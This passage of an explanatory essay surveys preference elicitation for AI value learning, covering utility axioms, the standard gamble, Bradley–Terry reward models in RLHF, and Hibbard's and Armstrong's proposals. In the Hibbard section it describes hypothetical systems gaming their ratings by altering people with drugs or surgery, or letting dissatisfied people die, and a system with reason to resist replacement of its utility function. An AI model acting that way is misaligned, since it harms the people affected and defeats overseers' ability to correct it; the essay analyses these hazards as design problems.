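# Eliciting coherent preferences for AI value learning: transitivity, independence and constructed choices

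## Coherent preferences, utility functions and value learning

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour. Researchers turned to it because many goals are too complex or too vague for a programmer to write down. The system usually stores what it learns as a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the person prefers the option with the higher expected number. Such a function exists only if the person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions. People's answers often violate these conditions, so some researchers have looked for better ways of asking.

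Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes someone who takes sugar in coffee but cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, this person prefers the one with less sugar, and so prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But one lump and three do taste different, and this person prefers three because it is sweeter. Each preference is sensible by itself, but no set of numbers assigned to the cups can represent all three. The first two preferences require a higher number for one lump than for three, while the last requires the opposite. Asking how *much* the person likes each cup would not help.

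Preferences that run in a circle like this form a cycle. Gustafsson holds that cycles are irrational because a trader could charge someone who has them for a series of swaps that ends where it began (the money pump of the title). Cycles pose a more basic problem for value learning, because no utility function fits them.

### The four conditions

The starting point is a preference relation, which records, for each pair of options, which one a person prefers or whether they are indifferent. The relation is complete if the person can compare every pair, with indifference counting as a comparison. People usually can compare investment portfolios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder choice, between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many people would have no view. A researcher who forces them to choose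 will still get a complete record, but it will be unclear whether their answers reflect judgements or are just picks.

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, a person who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water should like tea better than water. The sugar-taker's preferences are not transitive.

For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are enough to rank everything from worst to best, and any numbers that rise with the ranking will represent it. But these numbers can't guide decisions under risk. Suppose one pair of outcomes has the numbers 2 and 4 and another pair has 0 and 5. A coin flip over the first pair averages 3, and a coin flip over the second averages 2.5. If 5 is the highest number in the ranking, replacing it with 10 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the second average to 5,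 so the second coin flip now comes out ahead. To get numbers that can be meaningfully averaged, one has to ask about risky options too.

Two further conditions concern lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a ticket with a three-quarters chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of one in Amsterdam.

Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in someone's preferences, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. If someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, then some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to them as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. The usual objection is that many people think they would not accept any chance of dying, however small, for ten dollars. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the same people would cross a road to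 pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

Independence is the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) illustrates it with two coins. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however they feel about chocolate. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the condition as a cancellation law. As in algebra, whatever appears on both sides with the same probability drops out.

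Coherent preferences are preferences that satisfy all four conditions. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that these are exactly the preferences that a utility function can represent. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries one can build from them. A person's preferences over those lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the lottery L with the higher expected utility:

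EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities with which L yields the outcomes O₁ to Oₙ. The utilities are derived from the person's preferences and describe them, so the person need not calculate anything or have any numbers in mind.

The preferences also leave some freedom in the choice of numbers. If a person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a ticket with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have the utilities 0, 0.75 and 1. They can equally have 1, 4 and 5, since 4 is three-quarters of the way from 1 to 5. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions. This creates a problem for any system that serves more than one person. Two people may rank the three cities identically and accept the same odds, even though one longs to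 visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Their utility functions would look the same, so the system could not use them to work out who would gain more from the trip. Adding the two functions together is also meaningless without a further assumption about how to compare people.

The theorem establishes only that a utility function exists if preferences meet its conditions. Whether people *ought* to meet them is a separate question. Many philosophers, for instance, do not think that rationality requires completeness. The more common demand, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, is that someone with gaps in their preferences should be able to fill them without breaking the other conditions.

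### The standard gamble

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result provides a way to measure utility, called the standard gamble. The method assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. To measure an outcome A in between, a researcher offers the person a choice between A for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The researcher varies p until the person is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, the lottery's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so A has a utility of 0.7.

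This method is useful because it settles choices nobody has asked about. Suppose it gives a second outcome, B, a utility of 0.4. A coin flip between A and the worst outcome has a utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, so the person should prefer B for certain. This calculation relies on independence, which allows us to replace A in the coin flip with the 70% lottery that the person finds equally good. The coin flip then amounts to a 35% chance of the best outcome, while B is as good as a 40% chance.

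If the person still picks the coin flip, no utility function fits all three answers. The arithmetic doesn't show which answer was a mistake, or whether any of them was. Someone who values certainty for its own sake, as many people seem to in the Allais paradox (a pair of choices that conflicts with independence), will require a high chance of the best outcome before giving up a sure thing. The standard gamble then records that preference for certainty as extra value in A.

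Health economists use the method routinely. In the interview study *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on Tissue- and Implant-based Breast Reconstruction?*, the interviewer started with a 100% chance of the patient's best outcome and lowered it step by step until the patient chose to have an intermediate outcome for certain. Each patient did this for seven intermediate outcomes.

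Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, put such questions online to 302 members of the British public, using health states that described seizures in people with a brain tumour. The researchers drafted the descriptions from the medical literature, then revised them with patients and clinicians. For the long-term states, respondents chose between ten years in the state and a gamble between ten years of perfect health and a painless death within a week. Mean utilities ranged from 0.504 for one mild seizure a year to 0.337 for a more serious type of seizure at least once a week.

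A seizure that lasts a day has to be valued differently, because hardly anyone can think sensibly about risking death to avoid one bad day. The researchers therefore replaced death in the gamble with a poor but survivable "anchor" state, which respondents had already valued against death. Suppose someone valued the anchor at 0.3 and was indifferent between the seizure and a gamble with a 40% chance of perfect health and a 60% chance of the anchor. The seizure's utility would then be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.

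Two details of this study affect what we can expect from careful questions. The standard deviations for the one-day seizures were about 0.37 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the mean combines very different answers. Respondents also filled in a table of eleven rows, with the risk falling by ten percentage points from row to row, and the software did not let them switch back and forth between the certain state and the gamble. This made everyone's answers consistent within each table, though some respondents may have been consistent without the restriction.

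### Answers that depend on the question

People regularly confuse independence with a second condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the names are so similar. The second condition requires that adding or removing a third option does not change the choice between two others. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* takes its examples from academics reviewing conference papers. Suppose a reviewer would choose paper A over paper B, but then an exceptional paper C turns up in the same pile, A looks mediocre beside it, and the reviewer chooses B over A. That violates independence of irrelevant alternatives but has no bearing on von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, which is about mixing risks, because the reviewer faces no lottery. Conversely, a person could make the same choices whatever other options were available and still violate von Neumann and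 Morgenstern's condition by treating certainty as special.

The reviewer shows context dependence, a change of preference caused by wording, order, question format or the other options on offer. Some decision theorists think much of it comes from poor descriptions of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher John Broome about a buyer choosing among three cars. The buyer compares the first and second on speed, the second and third on safety, and the first and third on beauty, and may end up with cyclic preferences. Broome argues that if the setting of the comparison changes what the buyer would be getting, the description of the car should mention it, and if it changes nothing, the preference should not change either. A full enough description should therefore prevent a cycle.

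This idea is attractive to anyone who designs questions, and it is close to the idea behind a constructed alternative, which is an option written for elicitation with its relevant features and context spelled out. But *Money-Pump Arguments* shows that if outcomes can be redescribed without restriction, every sequence of choices becomes coherent. The sugar-taker could always say that "three lumps when one was available" differs from "three lumps when two were available". A machine can't use this kind of coherence to predict the next choice. Someone has to decide which differences to include in the description, which means judging what matters.

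Better description also assumes that the person already has a preference to describe. A constructed preference is one formed while answering a question, not retrieved from memory. Most people know whether they like sugar, but probably few members of the British public had a settled view, before Robinson and colleagues asked, on what risk of death they would accept to be rid of weekly seizures. They presumably worked out an answer on the spot, and a different question might have led them to a different one. Such an answer can be thoughtful and sincere, but no one can check it against an earlier preference, because none existed.

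### From comparisons to a reward model

Systems that learn from people seldom use the standard gamble. Instead, people judge which of two things is better, many times over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work for tasks with no obvious scoring rule. People watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which they preferred. They could also mark the clips as equally good or impossible to compare. A neural network learned to predict these answers by scoring behaviour, while the agent learned to behave in ways that scored well. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

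The link between scores and choices was the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two options' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives the probability of choosing A as 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other. The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded choices most probable.

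Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and use them to fit a reward model, which gives numerical scores to an AI system's outputs. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard objective is the expected score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in the first step (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*). RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training language models, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

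The coherence conditions return here, though hardly anyone tests them. Christiano and colleagues left out the pairs that people could not compare, so completeness holds in their data only because the exceptions were removed. Transitivity is built into the formula. Suppose a third answer, C, scores 0. The formula predicts that people choose B over C 73% of the time, and it must then predict that they choose A over C 88% of the time, because the gap in scores is 2. If people in fact choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores will match all three figures. The usual justification is that each person has a fixed utility for every option and random noise disturbs it at the moment of choice, which treats all incoherence as noise. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes however clear the difference. When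 the formula covers choices from longer lists, it also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to the Stanford course, this assumption allows the model to use one score for each item, whereas without it the number of parameters would explode as the list grows.

The scores have no natural zero, just as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that in a language model, one can even add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted choice. A score of 3 on one question and 2 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better.

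The unit is a more serious problem. In the standard gamble it comes from the risks a person will run, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model it comes from how reliably people choose. If 99 people in 100 take eleven pounds over ten, the formula puts a gap of about 4.6 between the two scores, although the extra pound hardly matters to anybody. Two treatments for a grave illness get the same score if people split evenly between them. Yet the last step of RLHF maximises the *expected* score, which is legitimate if the scores are utilities of the kind the standard gamble measures. Pairwise choices between certain outcomes cannot provide such utilities without a further assumption about the noise in people's choices. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the assumptions behind RLHF that every preference and goal can be quantified. Even if that is true,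 the Bradley–Terry score may not be the right quantity.

The formula cannot represent cyclic preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers to one prompt. People prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each time with probability two-thirds. Matching each probability requires a score gap of log 2, about 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08. But the gaps around a cycle of any three numbers add up to zero. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The reward model then represents people as indifferent when they have clear preferences.

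A group of raters can produce this pattern even when each rater's preferences are coherent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Training data for reward models usually pool the choices of many raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that a Bradley–Terry fit on such data can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people's preferences against each other that nobody chose.

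There is reason to hope that well-made questions would produce a utility function, since careful description might well remove the cycles that come from vague or shifting options. It would do much less for raters who want different things. A good fit is also weak evidence of coherent preferences if the format blocks inconsistent answers, because such a format will yield consistent numbers from almost anyone. Even if the questions are good and the numbers fit, the function may express wishes that the questions helped to make rather than wishes people already had. When the answers come from a crowd, it may not express the wishes of anyone in it.

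## Proposals for eliciting values with constructed alternatives

People can tell from a short video clip whether a simulated robot is doing a backflip, but to judge a policy or a future society, they need to know what life there would be like. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that an AI system show people whole possible futures and ask for ratings. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed finding out how people would react to short questions they haven't yet been asked. Both proposals involve far more questions than anyone could answer, so both rely on a model that predicts the answers. Decision analysts, who help people through difficult choices, had already worked on similar problems with real people and much shorter lists of questions.

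### Hibbard's procedure

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the finding that people are bad at writing down their own values. In one set of experiments, men chose between photographs of two women, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had turned down. Many of the men then explained why they had preferred the photograph they were handed. Hibbard also thinks that any written rule will be ambiguous. He compares the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real usage did better than rules written by linguists. He argues that a machine should likewise learn values from an enormous number of particular judgements.

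In the first stage, a system observes people dealing with each other, their surroundings and AI companions for a period chosen by its designers. It finds the most probable model of the world, including the people in it, and takes no action except to report that model. Each companion talks to only one person, so that no companion can learn how society as a whole works.

A second system acts, and it needs a number for every future that its actions might bring about. Suppose one of the people is called Dana. The system lets the modelled Dana explore a simulation of a possible future, with pictures and sound, and then asks for a value between 0 and 1. The model is probabilistic, so the same question can get different responses. The system averages them, giving each response w the weight of its probability P(w):

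u(Dana, future) = Σ P(w)·w / Σ P(w)

The sums cover only runs in which the modelled Dana answers within a time limit. If she answers 0.8 with probability 0.6, answers 0.5 with probability 0.3 and otherwise doesn't answer in time, the value is (0.48 + 0.15) / 0.9 = 0.7.

The system does this for all N people and takes the mean:

U(future) = [u(person 1, future) + … + u(person N, future)] / N

It then chooses the actions with the highest expected U, possibly giving less weight to the distant future. Models of parents or guardians answer on behalf of small children.

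Hibbard concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's ratings. He limits ratings to between 0 and 1 as a version of "one person, one vote". Someone who rates every future the same has no influence on the result, and someone who only uses ratings between 0.4 and 0.6 has at most a fifth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale, even if they care just as much. Hibbard also adjusts the average in favour of the worst off, so that raising someone from 0.1 to 0.3 counts for more than raising someone else from 0.7 to 0.9. He considered maximising the lowest rating instead, but then one person whom nothing could satisfy might determine the result.

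Hibbard acknowledges that no computer in this universe could carry out the full calculation, so a real system would have to sample futures and approximate. He wrote before language models could stand in for human choosers, so the modelled Dana is easier to imagine now than in 2015.

### Why the present person judges the future

Hibbard first considers having people who live in a future rate it, so that the modelled Dana of the future rates her own recent experience. But the system can change the people who give the ratings. If a drug or an operation made everyone answer 1, the system would get a better score from that than from any real improvement in their lives. Hibbard's 2001 proposal, that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces and voices and treat it as a reward, had the same flaw.

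Hibbard's solution is to have the present Dana judge the future. She might give 0.1 to a world of people made content by surgery, although everyone in it would give it 1. The system cannot later change the rating she would give today, so it gains nothing by altering her. Hibbard also includes only people alive now, since the system might otherwise create new people who are easy to please. He counts a dead person's rating as 0, because if the system dropped the dead from the average, it could raise its score by letting dissatisfied people die.

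This solution has drawbacks. The present Dana judges the future without living in it, which Hibbard admits is less accurate, though he expects people in the aggregate to recognise a catastrophe when they see one. She also judges by today's standards. Hibbard asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to run our world, and concludes that the system must relearn people's values periodically. But a system that maximises its current function has a reason to prevent that function from being replaced. To address this, Hibbard proposes a more complicated design in which the system models itself. Even if that design works, the people whose values are relearned will have lived under the system for some years, and it may have influenced their views.

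### Coherence guaranteed by the form of the question

Hibbard points out that designers may assign values to futures in any way they like, because preferences calculated from expected values "will always obey the four assumptions" of von Neumann and Morgenstern. This is easy to check. Once every outcome has a number, every lottery has an expected number. Any two numbers can be compared, and "greater than" is transitive, so the preferences are complete and transitive. If B's number lies between those of A and C, some weighted average of the outer two equals it, which gives continuity. For independence, mix lotteries L and M with a third lottery N, keeping a share q of the original in each case. The expected values are:

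q·EU(L) + (1 − q)·EU(N)  and  q·EU(M) + (1 − q)·EU(N)

The last term is the same on both sides, so the comparison between L and M decides the matter.

This argument would hold even if the numbers came from rolling dice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is informative because it starts with a person's preferences and shows that they fit a utility function. Hibbard's procedure instead starts with a utility function, and the resulting coherent preferences are the machine's.

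Suppose someone rates three futures separately and gives A 0.7, B 0.6 and C 0.5. The same person then compares them in pairs and chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

| Pair | Person's choice | Future with the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| C and A | C | A |

The ratings match two of the three choices, and no ratings could match all three. They also don't show that the cycle exists. If the machine has to decide between A and C, it will bring about A, although the person would have picked C. Several algorithms can remove cycles, but they all need at least the conflicting choices as input, and the data here don't include them.

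The ratings might still be better evidence than the choices. Perhaps the person considered each future as a whole when rating it but compared C and A on a single striking feature. Or they might have considered the futures as a whole when choosing and focused on a single feature when rating. Slovic argues in *The construction of preference* that methods of asking that should be equivalent often produce systematically different answers, and that this is one reason to think people construct preferences as they answer. A system that uses only one method can't detect these differences.

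We also learn less about a person's attitude to risk from a rating than from a standard gamble. People arrive at a 0.6 in the standard gamble by weighing risks, but the modelled Dana simply rated a future 0.6. Offered a 65% chance of the best future and a 35% chance of the worst, the machine would give up her 0.6 future and gamble. She might be horrified, because her ratings make the machine's attitude to risk coherent but don't ensure that it matches her own.

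### Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong observes that people have very few preferences in mind at any moment. Someone busy explaining an idea is not thinking about music or politics, but could immediately answer questions about either. Armstrong wants to define these accessible but inactive preferences. Asking someone for one of them is a much smaller request than asking them to rate a whole future.

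He describes a person as using small mental models, each with a few features that can vary. Someone thinking about a group of friends might have in mind who is sleeping with whom and which of the others know about it. A judgement J compares two sets of situations, S and T, within such a model. Its sign records which one the person thinks better and its size records how strongly. Swapping the two reverses the sign:

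J(S, T) = −J(T, S)

If the person values honesty, J might rank a situation in which a friend knows about an affair above an otherwise identical one in which the friend believes a lie. J is undefined for most pairs because the person has never compared them.

A hypothetical is a short event that would lead the person to make such a judgement, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on television. The person only has to think, not reply. Armstrong imagines every short event that could happen to someone over a week or so, and treats each as if it were the first of that week, so earlier questions can't influence the person's judgement as they could in a real survey. Keeping the events short also gives the AI little opportunity to change people's values while learning them. Nobody could carry out all these interventions, so the AI would have to estimate their results.

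The "one step" goes beyond what the person has already considered. Armstrong's examples include unfamiliar philosophical thought experiments and whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe. He wants to know what people as they are would think when they first meet a new problem. He contrasts this with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

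The commenter Avturchin asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, since someone might answer the Neanderthal question at random and then rationalise the answer to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that it was "a bit of both". He expects answers to one-step questions to vary with phrasing and timing, and to contradict each other more than answers to ordinary questions do. But he doesn't expect them to be random, and he thinks the pattern of which questions lead to which answers is informative. He isn't worried about later rationalisation, because nobody will carry out most of the interventions.

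That deals with people becoming attached to an arbitrary answer, but the answer may still be arbitrary. Suppose a person would grant rights to "a lost tribe of ancient humans" and refuse them to "a surviving population of another human species". The AI has then learned two facts about the person's reactions, but neither fact determines which reaction it should act on.

Another commenter objected that someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, which seems to break the formula's rule that swapping reverses the sign. Armstrong called this a conditional preference, which stops being contradictory once the description includes the day. The commenter accepted this but worried that the missing detail had been so easy to overlook in such a simple case, since an AI built on the same formula might leave out other things that matter. The commenter also doubted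 that the mind contains preferences at all, and suspected that "preference" is a name for a pattern in what people do. If so, the AI would do better to study whatever produces the pattern.

### Combining partial preferences

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda, which aims to synthesise one person's preferences into a utility function, uses one-step hypotheticals as its input. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he says that the AI first has to identify people's mental models and the partial preferences in them. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. The AI then has to combine these partial preferences into an overall preference that respects as many of them as possible.

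Roughly, Armstrong would group similar partial preferences, extend each group to situations the person has not considered, and add the results together, giving more weight to stronger preferences. People's preferences about their own preferences would also affect the weights, so someone who wishes they were more generous would have their generous impulses count for more. Contradictions would then become trade-offs, so a person who wants both safety and adventure would get some of each.

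Armstrong thinks contradictory values are fairly manageable and worries more about underdefined ones. His example is a dubious politician who wins an election and begins to act like an authoritarian. People think they should resist tyranny and also put up with election results they dislike, and this case has features of both. They have no partial preference about it because they have never faced it, and no system of weights can supply one. He concludes that we should avoid futures so strange that our moral categories break down, although he does not oppose very large changes as such.

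He still wants a utility function, for two reasons. First, he expects agents without one to be unstable, because needless losses of value would push them to acquire one in ways nobody controls. Second, he expects people to become better at altering their own minds and then to face the same pressure. Starting with an adequate function seems safer to him than waiting to see which one emerges.

Many philosophers would prefer to let people revise their views until their preferences and their preferences about preferences agree, a state known as reflective equilibrium. Armstrong thinks this state is too easy to reach, because someone who cares about only one thing, or about nothing, is already in it. He would accept a messier result to keep more of what people value.

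Armstrong's approach has one clear advantage over Hibbard's. Partial preferences can contradict each other, so the AI can detect that a person favours C over A before it combines the preferences. How the AI should handle the contradiction depends on the weights, and Armstrong admits that the choice of method is partly arbitrary.

### Three treatments of context

Both proposals must account for the way people's answers change with context. Carlson and Bond (2006) note that even seemingly trivial differences in context can dramatically alter the preferences people report. An AI can make the context part of the option, hold it fixed, or average over different contexts.

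Armstrong included the context in the option when he added the day to the apple and the orange. Another example comes from the economist Amartya Sen, whose cases Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss at length in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* A guest choosing first from three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest when only the two smaller slices are on the plate. If we record only the slices, the guest's preference between those two seems to depend on whether a third is present. Describing the options as "the largest slice on the plate" and "the second-largest slice" shows that the guest is following a rule of good manners. This description is also more useful because it predicts what the guest will do with four slices.

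In Sen's other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine. A good description of the tea option would include this information, because it changes what the guest would be accepting.

It is simpler to hold the context fixed, as Armstrong does by making each question the first of the week and Hibbard does by having everyone judge from the present. This makes answers easier to compare, but they may hold only for the chosen context. The AI might have learned something different if it had picked a week when the person was ill or had just watched a documentary about Neanderthals. Someone must decide which contexts are suitable for learning what a person values, and that is partly a decision about which version of the person to listen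 to.

Hibbard also averages, expecting the mean over many responses and many people to filter out inconsistencies like noise in a signal. Whether this works depends on what is averaged. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data the model learns from, such as a person's mood, their income or the instructions they were working under. They prove that fitting a function to people's ratings by least squares recovers each option's average utility across the hidden contexts. If people make pairwise choices and the system fits a Bradley–Terry model, it ranks the options by Borda count instead. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over another option.

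Their example is a chatbot that advises college applicants and can either mention a grant for low-income students or leave it out. Suppose, using invented ratings, that 80% of the students have high incomes and rate the answer 0.45 with the grant and 0.5 without it, while the other 20% rate it 1 with the grant and 0 without it. The average rating is 0.56 with the grant and 0.4 without it. But in pairwise choices, the answer without the grant wins 80% of the time, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The same could happen within one person who mildly prefers one thing on most days and desperately needs another on the rest.

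Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not how strongly. The two rankings do agree under some conditions, for instance when the hidden context adds independent noise with the same bell-shaped distribution to every option's value. The limit on comparisons is a point in favour of Hibbard's ratings, but only if 0.5 means the same thing in every context. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

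One proposal is that a model should learn a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data is affecting the answers. Researchers tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of their method, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data. The figure fell to 53% when the researchers combined the two sets without recording which instruction the raters had followed. An average would have hidden this disagreement. The range helps designers find the options that missing context may be affecting, but it doesn't identify that context.

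### When descriptions become too fine

As with the sugar-taker, writing enough context into the options can make any behaviour coherent. For the person who chose A over B, B over C and C over A, we can assign 1 to "A when the alternative was B", "B when the alternative was C" and "C when the alternative was A", and 0 to the three rejected options, described in the same way. These numbers match all three choices, whereas the ratings matched only two.

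The trick works for anything. Let h be the full history up to some moment, including everything on offer, and let a be an action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the person does a after h, and 0 otherwise

People maximise this function whatever they do, and so does a coin, because the function assigns 1 to however it lands. The function fits perfectly because it is a copy of the record, so we can't use it to predict what the person would choose if A, B and C were all available.

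This matters for Hibbard's procedure because his outcomes are whole histories of the world, and any two that differ in the slightest detail may receive different values. Asking whether someone's preferences over such histories are coherent is therefore hardly a test, since no two choices ever involve the same option.

Decision theorists noticed the danger decades ago, while discussing the Allais paradox. In the first choice, a person can take 100 million francs for certain, or a lottery with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, the person can take an 11% chance of 100 million or a 10% chance of 500 million. The economist Maurice Allais thought it reasonable to choose the certain 100 million in the first case and the chance of 500 million in the second, which violates independence. One defence of independence is that winning nothing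 after turning down a certain fortune involves regret, and so is a different outcome from winning nothing in the second choice. Independence then no longer applies to the pair. The psychologist Amos Tversky objected that if one may always interpret outcomes to satisfy the axioms, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

Baccelli and Mongin add that this defence is unfinished. Someone who takes the safe 100 million may also feel regret on learning that the lottery would have paid 500 million. Once regret is counted wherever it could arise, the result depends on how the different regrets balance. When they apply existing theories of regret and disappointment, they can either keep the axiom or explain Allais's choices, but not both.

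Philosophers have proposed rules for deciding when two outcomes are different. John Broome's rule is to separate them only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin object that an observer can then excuse a choice with a reason that never occurred to the person. For example, the observer might cite good manners to explain why a guest took the small slice of cake, when the guest just wasn't hungry. Baccelli and Mongin think it better to separate outcomes only if the person actually prefers one of them. That can be hard to establish, because although a guest can easily explain why they took the small slice, few people would understand if asked whether the two ways of winning nothing in Allais's example are different outcomes for them.

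A researcher can at least choose the relevant features before seeing any answers, and hold back some choices to test the resulting function. A description that includes good manners should predict which slice someone chooses from a plate of four, but one that only lists the slices on each plate will fail to predict choices from a new plate.

### What decision analysts do

Decision analysts face the same problem on a smaller scale when, for example, they help a public agency weigh jobs against wildlife. Few people already know how much of one they would give up for the other. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) argue in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* that measuring preferences is therefore more like architecture than archaeology, because the analyst helps people build their values rather than uncovering existing ones. This can be done well or badly, so they propose a "building code", a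 set of guidelines for avoiding faults that commonly arise while people form preferences.

One longstanding safeguard is the consistency check, in which the analyst asks for the same information in two ways. For example, after a series of standard gambles, the analyst can offer a choice whose answer the measured utilities already predict. If the person chooses differently, the analyst goes back over all the answers with them. The check requires one extra question and is useful because it can reveal inconsistent answers. Hibbard's modelled people are never asked such a question, although it would be easy to add.

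Payne and colleagues also hold that the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. One would want to question people amid the distractions of a shop to predict what shoppers will buy, but remove the distractions to design a policy that people will be content with later. Hibbard's proposal uses a single model for both purposes, but better prediction can't replace a building code. The first system learns to predict people, so the better its model, the more faithfully the modelled Dana will reproduce the real Dana's errors when the second system asks her a badly framed question.

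*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an attempt to put the code into practice with two managers of oyster habitats. The managers first learned the methods through training tasks, then used them on a familiar decision, and then turned to the problem of interest. The aim was to reduce the prominence effect, in which people give the most important feature of an option more weight when choosing than when they state trade-offs directly. The managers' weights appeared to be free of this effect, but two people are too few to show that the training was responsible. The process took far more effort than anyone spends on a typical comparison between two chatbot answers.

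### Pointing out the conflict

A simpler proposal is that when an AI finds that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it could point this out and ask them to resolve the conflict. The person, rather than a formula, would then decide which preference to give up, and anyone who checked the result could see what had changed and why. Experiments would need to test whether people do resolve such conflicts when they see them.

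Mistaken rewards can be hard to correct once an AI agent has learned from them. Suppose a person rewards an agent for its behaviour as it learns, and then gives a reward that conflicts with earlier ones. If the latest judgement is right, the agent has already learned from mistaken rewards. Undoing that would mean returning to a saved copy and repeating the training with corrected rewards, which is expensive for a large model. Correction is easier if the system keeps a record of comparisons and fits a reward model to them, since the developers can correct the record and refit the reward model before training the agent.

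There may also be too many conflicts to discuss. A hundred options contain 161,700 sets of three, any of which could form a cycle, so the AI would have to choose which conflicts to raise. It would also have to word them carefully, because "You seem to have made a mistake about C" invites a different reply from "Is there something about C that matters only when A is the alternative?" The second question may bring out a real reason, which the AI can then write into the description of the option, but it may also prompt the person to invent one.

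## Mathematical methods for turning inconsistent choices into a ranking

If there are too many conflicts to talk through with a person, an AI system has to settle most of them by formula. Mathematicians usually begin by drawing the choices as a graph, with a point for each option and an arrow from the preferred option to the rejected one. A cycle of preferences appears as a loop of arrows. Each arrow can be given a number for the strength of the preference.

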